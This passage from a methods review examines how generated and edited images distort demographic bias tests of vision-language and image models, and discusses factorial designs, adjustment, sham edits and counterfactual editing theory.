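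The irregularity is not proof of an error, because it could also happen if the model could answer "both" and the scoring credited each person. Raj and colleagues mention "both" and "none" as options for some identity questions, and Gemini 3 Flash's low totals suggest it often declined to choose. Repeating the PATA comparison with left/right options would show whether the close agreement holds without identity names, and publishing the individual answers would show whether any appear twice.

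### Replacing VLBiasBench's pictures with photographs

Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison with FairFace, a collection of face photographs with race and gender labels. They swapped each generated picture for a random photograph with the same label and kept the question unchanged. The accuracy of 15 models on multiple-choice questions changed by an average of 3.4 percentage points for race and 3.0 for gender.

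Three MiniGPT models account for about two-thirds of this change. All three were 7 to 15 points more accurate with photographs. The other 12 models changed by about 1.5 points on average.

This is useful evidence that most models can answer the questions equally well with either kind of picture, but it does not measure gaps between groups. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly for Black people and 50% for white people has the same average accuracy as a model with the opposite results. The photographs also replaced pictures only in a part of the benchmark where the text supplies most of the context, so accuracy could stay the same because the pictures matter little there.

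The story-writing test comes closer to measuring group gaps. Wang and colleagues ran it with 17 models on about 10% of the samples, and the ranking of the models again hardly changed, with correlations of 0.993 for race and 0.988 for gender. But with photographs, the average race gap fell by about a third, from 0.102 to 0.070, and the average gender gap fell by about a quarter, from 0.097 to 0.073. The race gap shrank for all 17 models.

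Wang and colleagues suggest that the FairFace photographs produced smaller gaps because they are simple portraits, while many of the generated pictures show activities and backgrounds. This is plausible, but the generated scenes may have differed between groups, and those differences could have caused part of the original gaps. Or richer scenes may have given the models more to write about, which would let existing biases show more clearly. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it changed both the source of the pictures and their content. Photographs of people in similar scenes would be a better comparison, though Wang and colleagues say such collections with precise demographic labels are hard to find.

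A high correlation can also hide differences in size in other kinds of checks. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) compared how a gender signal changed across Qwen2-VL's internal layers for photographs and for generated pictures, using only ten images per condition. The correlation between the two was 0.90 for construction workers (p = 0.006) and 0.64 for nurses (p = 0.122).

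The paper attributes the weaker result to the small number of images. But both p-values match a correlation over seven points, which suggests that the small number of layers compared also limited the test. More importantly, even a correlation of 0.90 does not show that the gender signal was equally strong in both sets, because two curves can rise and fall together while one stays far below the other.

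### One CLIP model on three sets of pictures

The largest disagreement comes from Sirotkin and colleagues, who tested one CLIP model on real web photographs, edits of those photographs with only the exposed skin redrawn, and *SocialCounterfactuals*, whose pictures were generated with attention shared between prompts. The table shows how often the model recognised the person's gender.

| Pictures | Men recognised | Women recognised | Gap in points | Self-similarity gap |
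|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 78.39% | 92.82% | 14.43 | 0.071 |
| Skin-only edits | 92.25% | 97.22% | 4.97 | 0.067 |
| *SocialCounterfactuals* | 99.46% | 99.92% | 0.46 | 0.019 |

CLIP turns each picture into a list of numbers, and self-similarity is the average similarity between the lists for pictures of one gender. By this measure, pictures of women were more alike than pictures of men in all three sets. The skin-only edits almost reproduced the gap found with photographs, while *SocialCounterfactuals* produced a much smaller one.

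Sirotkin and colleagues treat the photographs as the standard. They conclude that their edits reveal the model's bias more accurately and that *SocialCounterfactuals* greatly underestimates it. On gender recognition, however, their own edits also show only about a third of the gap found with photographs.

The gap on *SocialCounterfactuals* is tiny because the dataset excludes sets in which CLIP could not reliably recognise the requested attributes. A related CLIP model will naturally do well on the remaining images, and when it recognises more than 99% of both men and women, there is almost no room for a gap. The result therefore reflects the filter more than it shows whether the tested model is biased.

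The skin-only edits had no such filter, but they may also make gender easier to recognise, because the inpainting model may draw faces with typically masculine or feminine features. Web photographs can include people whose faces are small, turned away or partly hidden. If errors on these photographs are more common for men, making everyone's gender clearer will shrink the gap in errors between men and women, even though the tested model has not changed.

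Medical images can produce similar shrinkage. Watanabe, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Facilitated Fairness Assessment of AI-based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, generated 81,600 images of melanoma, a type of skin cancer, in equal numbers for each combination of sex, age group and skin type. They compared how often three classifiers detected the cancer in these images and in real ones. The gaps between men and women, in percentage points, were:

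| Classifier | Real images | Generated images | Sex with more cancers detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGuide | 6.2 | 1.1 | Men |
| MelaNet | 8.8 | 1.2 | Men |
| SkinLesionDensenet | 15.7 | 9.9 | Women |

The gap was in the same direction in every case, and Watanabe and colleagues conclude that generated images reproduce the bias patterns. But MelaNet's gap on generated images was less than a seventh of its gap on real images, so a developer who relied on the generated result would underestimate it.

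The results for skin type are less reassuring, because MelaNet detected the most melanomas on the lightest skin type in real images but on the darkest in generated ones. Watanabe and colleagues acknowledge that the generated skin did not become progressively darker as the requested skin type did. They point out that lighting and camera settings make brightness an unreliable guide to skin type in real images too. Even so, the skin in the generated images may have varied less than the requested skin types.

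### Why photographs are an imperfect yardstick

A test that reproduces the results from photographs may also reproduce the photographs' confounds. Chen and colleagues created FOCUS because race and gender are correlated with clothing and backgrounds in real photographs, which makes it hard to attribute a disparity to race or gender. Hirota and colleagues describe a related advantage of generated faces, which remove many background correlations that are difficult to control in real photographs.

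The formula for comparing two generators applies here too. If Δ_G is the difference in suit rates in the generated pictures and Δ_R the difference in the photographs, then

gap_G − gap_R = γ(Δ_G − Δ_R),

provided that the tested model responds to people and suits in the same way in both. A match can mean that the generator has copied the photographs' imbalance. This is a serious possibility for PATA, because its photographs come from the web, as do the training pictures of many generators.

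If a tester then makes a controlled set in which both groups wear suits equally often, a model that responds only to suits will show no gap. This result will differ from the one on the photographs, but it will correctly indicate that the model does not respond to faces.

The gender classifiers that Balakrishnan and colleagues trained are a real example of this. Skin colour appeared to affect the classifiers' results on portraits of politicians, but tests on controlled faces did not confirm the effect.

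The same reasoning applies to the CLIP results. In the web photographs, men and women may appear in different clothes and places, which may contribute to the 14.43-point gap. The skin-only edits put a male and a female version of each person in the same clothes and setting, so some of the drop to 4.97 points may come from removing those differences. Some may also come from clearer faces or from artifacts in the edits. Sirotkin and colleagues' comparison cannot separate these effects, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of the model's response to gender alone.

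The benchmark result also depends on which real photographs are used. The self-similarity gap for the same CLIP model was 0.071 on the web photographs but only about 0.03 on FairFace. In another gender-recognition test that Sirotkin and colleagues report for this model, it recognised 98.59% of men and 98.42% of women. That gap was 0.17 percentage points in favour of men, compared with 14.43 points in favour of women on the web photographs. A set of generated images could therefore appear accurate when compared with one of these results and badly wrong when compared with the other.

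Real photographs are a more useful check when they come from the setting in which people will use the model. For example, an employer may plan to use a model to screen photographs of job applicants. If a generated test gives the same gaps as a large, representative set of applicants' photographs, it is probably a good guide to how the model will treat applicants, even if clothing causes part of the gap. PATA's web pictures of people cooking are a poor substitute, because nothing suggests that the people in them dress or pose as applicants do.

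## Designs and statistics that separate the generator's contribution

Two models can show the same measured gap even though one responds only to faces and the other only to suits. Suppose one tester's pictures show suits on 55% of both groups, and the model scores everyone in group A at 57 and everyone in group B at 54. Another tester's pictures show suits on 70% of group A and 40% of group B, and a second model scores anyone in a suit at 60 and anyone else at 50. The gap formula, β + γ(p₁ − p₀), gives 3 + 0 × 0 = 3 for the first model and 0 + 10 × 0.3 = 3 for the second.

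| Pictures | Model that responds only to faces | Model that responds only to suits |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, suit | 57 | 60 |
| Group A, no suit | 57 | 50 |
| Group B, suit | 54 | 60 |
| Group B, no suit | 54 | 50 |
| Group A, average | 57 | 57 |
| Group B, average | 54 | 54 |

The averages are identical, but splitting the scores by clothing distinguishes the models. This works only because each group appears both with and without suits. If everyone in group A wears a suit and nobody in group B does, a response of 3 points to faces and none to suits predicts 57 for every picture of group A and 54 for every picture of group B. So does a response of 3 points to suits and none to faces, or of −7 to faces and 10 to suits. With a million pictures, we could estimate the sum, β + γ, very precisely and still not know how much of it comes from faces and how much from suits. Turbans and Sikh identity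 are almost as closely linked as suits and group A in this example.

Partial overlap is enough in principle, but it can require many more pictures. For groups of equal size, the number of pictures needed for a given precision grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between group and suit. If 70% of one group and 40% of the other wear suits, r is 0.30 and the tester needs about 10% more pictures than with balanced clothing. If the rates are 98% and 2%, r is 0.96 and the tester needs about 13 times as many as with balanced clothing.

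Researchers have already used independent assignment of features, statistical adjustment and crossed designs in demographic bias tests. Sham edits and adjustment through a generator's internal representation come from other fields, mainly political science and research on counterfactual images.

### Assigning clothes and settings independently of group

The most direct remedy is a factorial design, in which the tester requests every combination of group, clothing and setting equally often. With two groups, two outfits and three kitchens, there are 12 combinations, and 50 pictures of each make 600. Each outfit and each kitchen then appears equally often in both groups, and the tester can check whether a suit helps one group more than the other.

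Several bias tests use this design. Fraser and Kiritchenko crossed 50 scenes with two races and two genders. Kolli and colleagues put the same faces in each of eight clothing styles, and Hausladen and colleagues varied smiling, lighting and pose independently of race and gender.

Each new feature multiplies the number of pictures needed. Two outfits and three rooms would turn VIGNETTE's 24,675 activity pictures into 148,050. Choosing one outfit and one room for each activity, and putting them in the prompt for every identity, balances the requested features without adding any pictures. However, this would not suit identities such as "firefighter" or "wealthy", which need particular clothes.

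The design assumes that the generator draws what the tester requests. Suppose half of each group's prompts ask for a suit, and the generator draws one for 95% of those requests in group A and 75% in group B. If it never adds an unrequested suit, suits appear in 47.5% of group A's images and 37.5% of group B's. A tested model that adds 10 points for a suit will show a gap of 1 point between the groups' average scores, even though the requests were balanced.

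Image features that the prompt does not mention can still vary with the demographic group. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Imai and Nakamura, 2024) describes the same problem in generated text.

### Measuring the other features and adjusting for them

If the pictures already exist, the tester can label their clothing and compare people who are dressed alike. Suppose there are 100 pictures of each group, with these average scores:

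| Group | In a suit | Not in a suit | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61 (70 pictures) | 51 (30 pictures) | 58 |
| B | 60 (40 pictures) | 50 (60 pictures) | 54 |

The measured gap is 4 points, but group A leads by only 1 point both among people in suits and among people without them. The adjusted gap is therefore 1 point, and the difference in how often the groups wear suits accounts for the other 3. A regression on group and clothing gives the same adjusted gap.

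Labelling errors weaken the adjustment. If annotators miss one suit in five, they put 14 suited people from group A and 8 from group B in the "no suit" category. Group A's average in that category rises to 54.2 and group B's to 51.2, a difference of 3 points. Weighting the two categories by their overall size gives an adjusted gap of about 2.1 points, so the adjustment removes less than two-thirds of the confounding.

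VIGNETTE's annotations do not record what each person wore, so a tester doing this would have to collect new labels and check their accuracy separately for each group.

Balakrishnan and colleagues applied regression adjustment to a bias test of gender classifiers. The method's main weakness is that it cannot correct for features nobody has measured, such as the unlabelled earrings in their images.

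Researchers can also adjust the generator instead of the answers. *DoubleGen* (Luedtke and Fukumizu, 2025) asks what photographs of celebrities would look like if everyone smiled. In the collection it uses, 65% of smiling faces are female, compared with 58% of all faces, so a generator trained only on the smiling ones would produce too many women. If the two groups differed only in gender, giving each smiling man about a third more weight than each smiling woman would restore the share to 58%.

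DoubleGen combines such weights with a second model that predicts what the missing smiling pictures would look like. The training objective is valid if either the weights or the predictions are right. A similar method could train a generator to draw several religious groups in comparable rooms. But it requires retraining and corrects only for measured features, so it would not solve the earring problem.

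### Sham edits in every group

A sham edit passes a picture through the editor without changing the demographic attribute, to measure how editing alone affects the tested model's answers.

Suppose a tester leaves photographs of white men untouched and edits copies to show Black men. The tested model scores the originals at 60 and the edited copies at 54, a gap of 6 points. The tester then has the editor redraw the white men's faces without changing their race, and the score falls to 57. Editing alone appears to lower the score by 3 points. If it lowers the score of the copies showing Black men by the same amount, the remaining gap is 3 points.

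Before subtracting, the tester should run the same sham edit on photographs of Black men. If their score falls by only 1 point, it is unclear which drop applies to a photograph of a white man edited to show a Black man. If the editing itself lowered the score of the edited copies by 3 points, the corrected gap is 3 points, and if it lowered the score by 1 point, the corrected gap is 5. The tester should report that range. The case for subtracting 3 would be much stronger if the sham edit had lowered the score by 3 points in both groups.

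Even the range is valid only if changing someone's race distorts the image no more than redrawing a face of the same race. A sham edit cannot reveal artifacts that appear only when the attribute changes, such as a smile that fades when the editor turns a white man into a Black man.

The idea has a formal basis in research on counterfactual images. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) derives three properties that correct counterfactuals must have. One of them, composition, requires that setting an attribute to the value it already has leaves the picture unchanged. If f(x, a, a*) is the result of changing picture x from attribute a to attribute a*, then

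f(x, a, a) = x.

Effectiveness requires that the requested change actually appears. Reversibility requires that changing the attribute and then changing it back restores the original.

Researchers usually measure composition as a distance between pictures. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) repeats the null edit and measures the resulting distortion. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) proposes a stricter check, which tests whether the result depends on the path taken through a sequence of edits. For a bias test, the change in the tested model's answers is more relevant than the distance between pictures, because a small change in a person's expression may matter more than a large change in a wall's texture.

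A good composition score can be misleading. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that a model that always returns the original picture is useless but scores perfectly on composition and reversibility. An image editor instructed to "change nothing" may return the original picture too, and the tester would wrongly conclude that editing has no effect. Asking for a new face of the same race and gender is a better sham edit, because the editor has to redraw the same region as in the real test.

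A null edit can also be hard to define for diffusion models. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) uses different guidance strengths for the attributes an edit should change and those it should preserve. A null edit changes no attributes, so there is no obvious way to assign the strengths. The paper therefore evaluates effectiveness and reversibility instead.

FOCUS probably already contains most of the images needed for a sham test, because one of the ten versions that Chen and colleagues made of each photograph will usually match the original person's race and gender. Comparing the tested models' answers for that version and the untouched photograph would show how editing itself affects the answers. However, with only 48 originals, some groups may have too few photographs to compare this effect reliably between groups.

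### Crossing generators with tested models

A tester who has several generators and several tested models can run every combination and split the variation in the gaps. The usual statistical model is

gap = overall mean + generator effect + tested-model effect + interaction + random error.

The generator effect is the amount that one generator's pictures add to the demographic gap equally for all tested models. The interaction is the part of the pictures' effect that differs between models. Separating the interaction from random error requires several independent sets of pictures from each generator.

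Treating the generator effect as the artifacts and the tested-model effect as the bias can be badly wrong. Suppose generator 1 draws suits on group A 30 percentage points more often than on group B, and generator 2 does so 10 percentage points more often. One tested model adds 10 points to a person's score for a suit and ignores faces. The other ignores suits and adds 2 points for faces from group A.

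| Measured gap | Generator 1 | Generator 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that responds only to suits | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Model that responds only to faces | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

Both tested models have an average gap of 2 points, so the analysis assigns none of the variation to the tested model. It assigns half to the generator and half to the interaction. Yet only one of the models responds to faces, which is the difference the tester cares about. Like any comparison between generators, the analysis also misses an imbalance that they all share.

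Measuring the suits lets the tester plot each tested model's gap against the generator's imbalance in suits. For the suit-based model, the gap falls from 3 to 1 as the imbalance falls from 0.3 to 0.1, a slope of 10, and the line reaches zero when the imbalance is zero. For the face-based model, the line is flat at 2. The slope estimates γ, and the value at zero imbalance estimates β. This works if the generators do not differ in other features that affect the answers. Each extra feature adds another slope to estimate, so two generators are enough for only one feature.

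Wang and colleagues compared the rankings of 15 tested models across generators, and Chen and colleagues tested three models on images from each of two editors. One of Chen and colleagues' measures was Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when a group's answers have the same distribution as everyone's and grows as the distributions move apart. They describe it as comparatively stable across the two editors because it differed by an average of only 0.042 to 0.074, depending on the model and question.

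Those differences between the editors were several times larger than the disparities found on the full dataset. When Chen and colleagues repeated the same questions on all 480 pictures with some randomness in the answers, the average divergences were between 0.006 and 0.017. The comparison is rough, because the editor check used only two photographs per occupation and such small samples inflate the divergence. But it gives little support to the claim of stability, and without repeated edits by the same editor, we cannot tell how much of the difference is noise.

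### Adjusting through the generator's internal representation

Imai and Nakamura's method also tries to adjust for features that nobody has thought of and so nobody has labelled. It uses the internal numbers that the generator turns into the final text or picture. If this last step involves no randomness, those numbers determine everything in the output, including the unlabelled features.

For a bias test, the procedure would have four steps:

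1. Generate the pictures with an open model and save the internal representation, R, of each one.
2. Train a neural network to compress R into a shorter summary, f, that predicts the tested model's answer within each group.
3. Use f to estimate the probability, π, that a picture with that summary shows the first group.
4. Compare the groups' answers while holding f constant.

Let D be 1 for the first group and 0 for the second, and let Y be the tested model's answer. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the network's predicted answers for a picture with summary f if it showed the first or the second group. The estimated gap is the average over all pictures of

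μ₁ − μ₀ + D(Y − μ₁)/π − (1 − D)(Y − μ₀)/(1 − π).

The difference μ₁ − μ₀ is the predicted gap when the other features stay the same. The remaining terms use the actual answers to correct the predictions, and give more weight to pictures that look unusual for their group, such as those with clothing rarely seen in that group.

The full representation, R, must be compressed because it determines the whole picture, including the person's group. Two pictures with the same R therefore can't show different groups, so adjusting for R directly would remove the overlap between groups that the comparison needs. The summary is supposed to keep whatever affects the answer other than group membership and drop features that only reveal the group.

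Imai and Nakamura tested the method on 4,000 biographies of invented politicians, written by the language model Llama 3. The feature of interest was a military background, and the confounds were the biography's topic and emotional tone, which the method did not receive as labels. In this simulation, where the true effect was known, the estimates had little bias, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, even with only 1,000 biographies.

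They then chose a feature and a confound that were almost the same topic. All the methods they compared, including their own, did poorly, and the errors grew as the confounding became stronger. Many of the estimated probabilities π were close to zero, which was at least a warning sign. The method depends on what Imai and Nakamura call separability, which means that the feature of interest can change while the confounds stay the same.

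On real survey data, the method estimated that a military background raised voters' ratings of a candidate by 4.9 points out of 100 (95% interval 1.9 to 8.6). Two earlier methods that learn their own representation of the text gave estimates of −4.3 and +45.7 points, the second of which is not credible even though the true effect is unknown.

The method has also given plausible results on pictures. Imai and Nakamura recreated protest photographs with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 and used the compressed version of each, which has 16,384 numbers instead of the 786,432 in the pixels. The two Stable Diffusion versions gave similar estimates of how much night-time scenes raise perceived violence. The same kind of network applied directly to the pixels gave a much larger estimate, which suggests that it did not fully adjust for confounding. The judgments of violence came from people, and the study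 examined the effect of darkness rather than race or gender.

The method needs a generator with public weights, so VIGNETTE's FLUX.1 pictures would be candidates. Pictures from a closed generator such as Gemini would first have to be recreated with an open one. Sample size is a bigger obstacle. VIGNETTE has about 150 activity pictures of each identity, so comparing two identities would use about 300, far fewer than the 1,000 biographies in the smallest simulation.

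When a test concerns race, adjusting for the summary f may also remove part of the response that the test is supposed to measure. Skin tone varies within racial groups, and if the tested model responds to that variation, f would include skin tone. Imai and Nakamura suggest checking separability by changing only the feature of interest and seeing whether the estimate stays the same. For images, this requires a reliable editor, so the tester would again have to find out what else the editor changes.

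### Tests with a known correct picture

Researchers cannot use ordinary photographs to check whether an image editor changed only what it should have, because no real photograph shows the same man as a woman. With medical images, they can simulate both versions. Stanley, Vigneshwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Ground Truth Counterfactuals for Comprehensive Evaluation of Causal Generative Models*, simulated brain scans of 2,002 subjects, each with and without a small deformation in one region. They trained two generators, MACAW and HVAE, to add the deformation to scans without it, then compared the results with the simulated scans of the same subjects that had it.

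Treat each picture as a long list of pixel values. Let z be the true change between the two scans and z̃ the change that the generator made. The paper defines effectiveness, E, and amplification, A, as

E = (z̃ · z)/‖z‖² and A = √(‖z̃‖² − (E‖z‖)²).

Effectiveness (E) is the share of the true change that the generator made, so a perfect score is 1. Amplification (A) is the size of everything else it changed. If the true change has length 10, and the generator moves 9 units in the right direction and 2 units sideways, E is 0.9 and A is 2. This assumes that unwanted changes always point sideways, but a real error could partly imitate the intended change.

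HVAE's scans were better than MACAW's when compared with the true scans. HVAE's effectiveness was mostly close to 1 and it made fewer unwanted changes, while MACAW's effectiveness varied more and in one example it altered areas throughout the brain. Stanley and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise the deformation, which is how researchers commonly check counterfactuals when they have no true version. This check ranked MACAW higher, because the classifier found the deformation in 98.0% of MACAW's scans and only 83.9% of HVAE's. It missed the deformation in some HVAE scans that contained almost exactly the right change.

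This is a serious problem for accuracy figures that rely on another model's labels, such as the 97.9% for FOCUS. An editor that exaggerates a group's typical features might score higher than one that makes a subtle, accurate change.

In the paper's published reviews, one reviewer reasonably asked how developers could know that failures on simulated scans would also occur in other tasks, and the same question applies to pictures of people. Computer-rendered people would be a closer equivalent for bias tests. The tester could change their skin tone or face shape while keeping the clothes, lighting and expression exactly the same. An image editor that failed on these pictures would be a poor choice for photographs, but one that passed might still fail on photographs.

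*To do(x) or not to do(x)* (Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas, 2026) compares three methods for deciding what should happen to the other features when one changes. The deterministic method keeps all other labelled features fixed. The undirected method lets them change according to their statistical associations. The causal method changes only the features that the altered feature causes, according to a diagram the researchers supply.

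The researchers first tested the methods on coloured handwritten digits, for which they had written the rules themselves. The deterministic method failed to change features that should have changed, and the undirected method changed features that should have stayed the same. The causal method did well in both situations, but only with the correct diagram. When the researchers reversed the arrows in one diagram, the causal method did as badly as the worse of the other two methods in each case.

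The true rules for chest X-rays are unknown, so Ibrahim and colleagues used software to estimate each feature from the image. They added or removed signs of pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, which should not change how old the patient looks. The estimated age was off by an average of 9.7 years with the undirected method, 3.5 with the deterministic method and 3.8 with the causal one. The age-estimating software probably caused much of the two smaller errors, since it was off by about 3 years even when the researchers set the age themselves.

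Changing the lung size showed that the disease in a picture can change even when its label is held constant. The deterministic and causal methods were both supposed to leave the disease unchanged, but the software detected a change in 32% and 31% of the pictures, respectively. For the undirected method, the figure was 56%.

Ibrahim and colleagues wanted to balance training data, but the three methods correspond to choices that a bias tester also faces. A plain prompt behaves much like the undirected method, because naming a religion also adds whatever accompanied that religion in the training pictures. A test of responses to faces alone needs the deterministic method. The causal method would need a diagram that specifies, for example, whether religion determines headwear and whether income determines the kitchen, and a mistake in that diagram would reintroduce confounds.

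### Why photographs do not determine the counterfactual

Pan and Bareinboim (2024) prove in *Counterfactual Image Editing* that photographs and their labels almost never determine how a particular picture would look if one feature were different. More training data would therefore not settle what the correct edited picture is.

In one of their examples, 20% of young people and 40% of old people have grey hair, and an editor has to make a young man without grey hair look old. If having grey hair in youth and having it in old age are independent, he should have a 40% chance of grey hair in the new picture. If instead everyone who is grey when young stays grey, these people make up half of the 40% who are grey when old. The other half must come from the 80% who were not grey when young, so his chance should be 20/80, or 25%.

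Both accounts produce the same collection of photographs, so no amount of such data can show which is right. The data still limit the answer to between 25% and 50%, because at least 20% and at most 40% of people must go from not grey to grey. This assumes that age is the only relevant difference between the young and old people in the photographs.

Pan and Bareinboim also prove that even a correct causal diagram of which features affect which does not solve the problem. In another of their examples, at every age, half of people smile. When changing a person's age, one model keeps whether they are smiling the same, and another always reverses it. The photographs and the diagram are compatible with both models.

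The same could happen with race in a bias test. Suppose half of the people in each racial group smile in the training photographs, and whenever an editor changes someone's race, it also removes their smile or adds one if they weren't smiling. If 80% of the tester's original photographs show smiling people, only 20% of the edited ones will. The editor fits its training data perfectly and still creates a difference of 60 percentage points in smiling between the groups.

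Bias tests are still possible under the theorem, because a tester does not need to know how a particular man would have looked as a member of another group. The tester only needs to decide which features both pictures must share and check that they do. A factorial design can likewise estimate the average response to faces without a true counterfactual for anyone. However, the theorem undermines the stronger claim that an edited photograph shows how the same person would have looked as a member of another race.

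Pan and Bareinboim replace the impossible guarantee with a weaker one. The user lists the labelled features that matter, which they call the care set, and the method keeps the behaviour of those features within the limits that the data and the diagram allow. All other features can change freely, so a tester who lists clothing and expression but not lighting has no guarantee that the lighting will stay the same.
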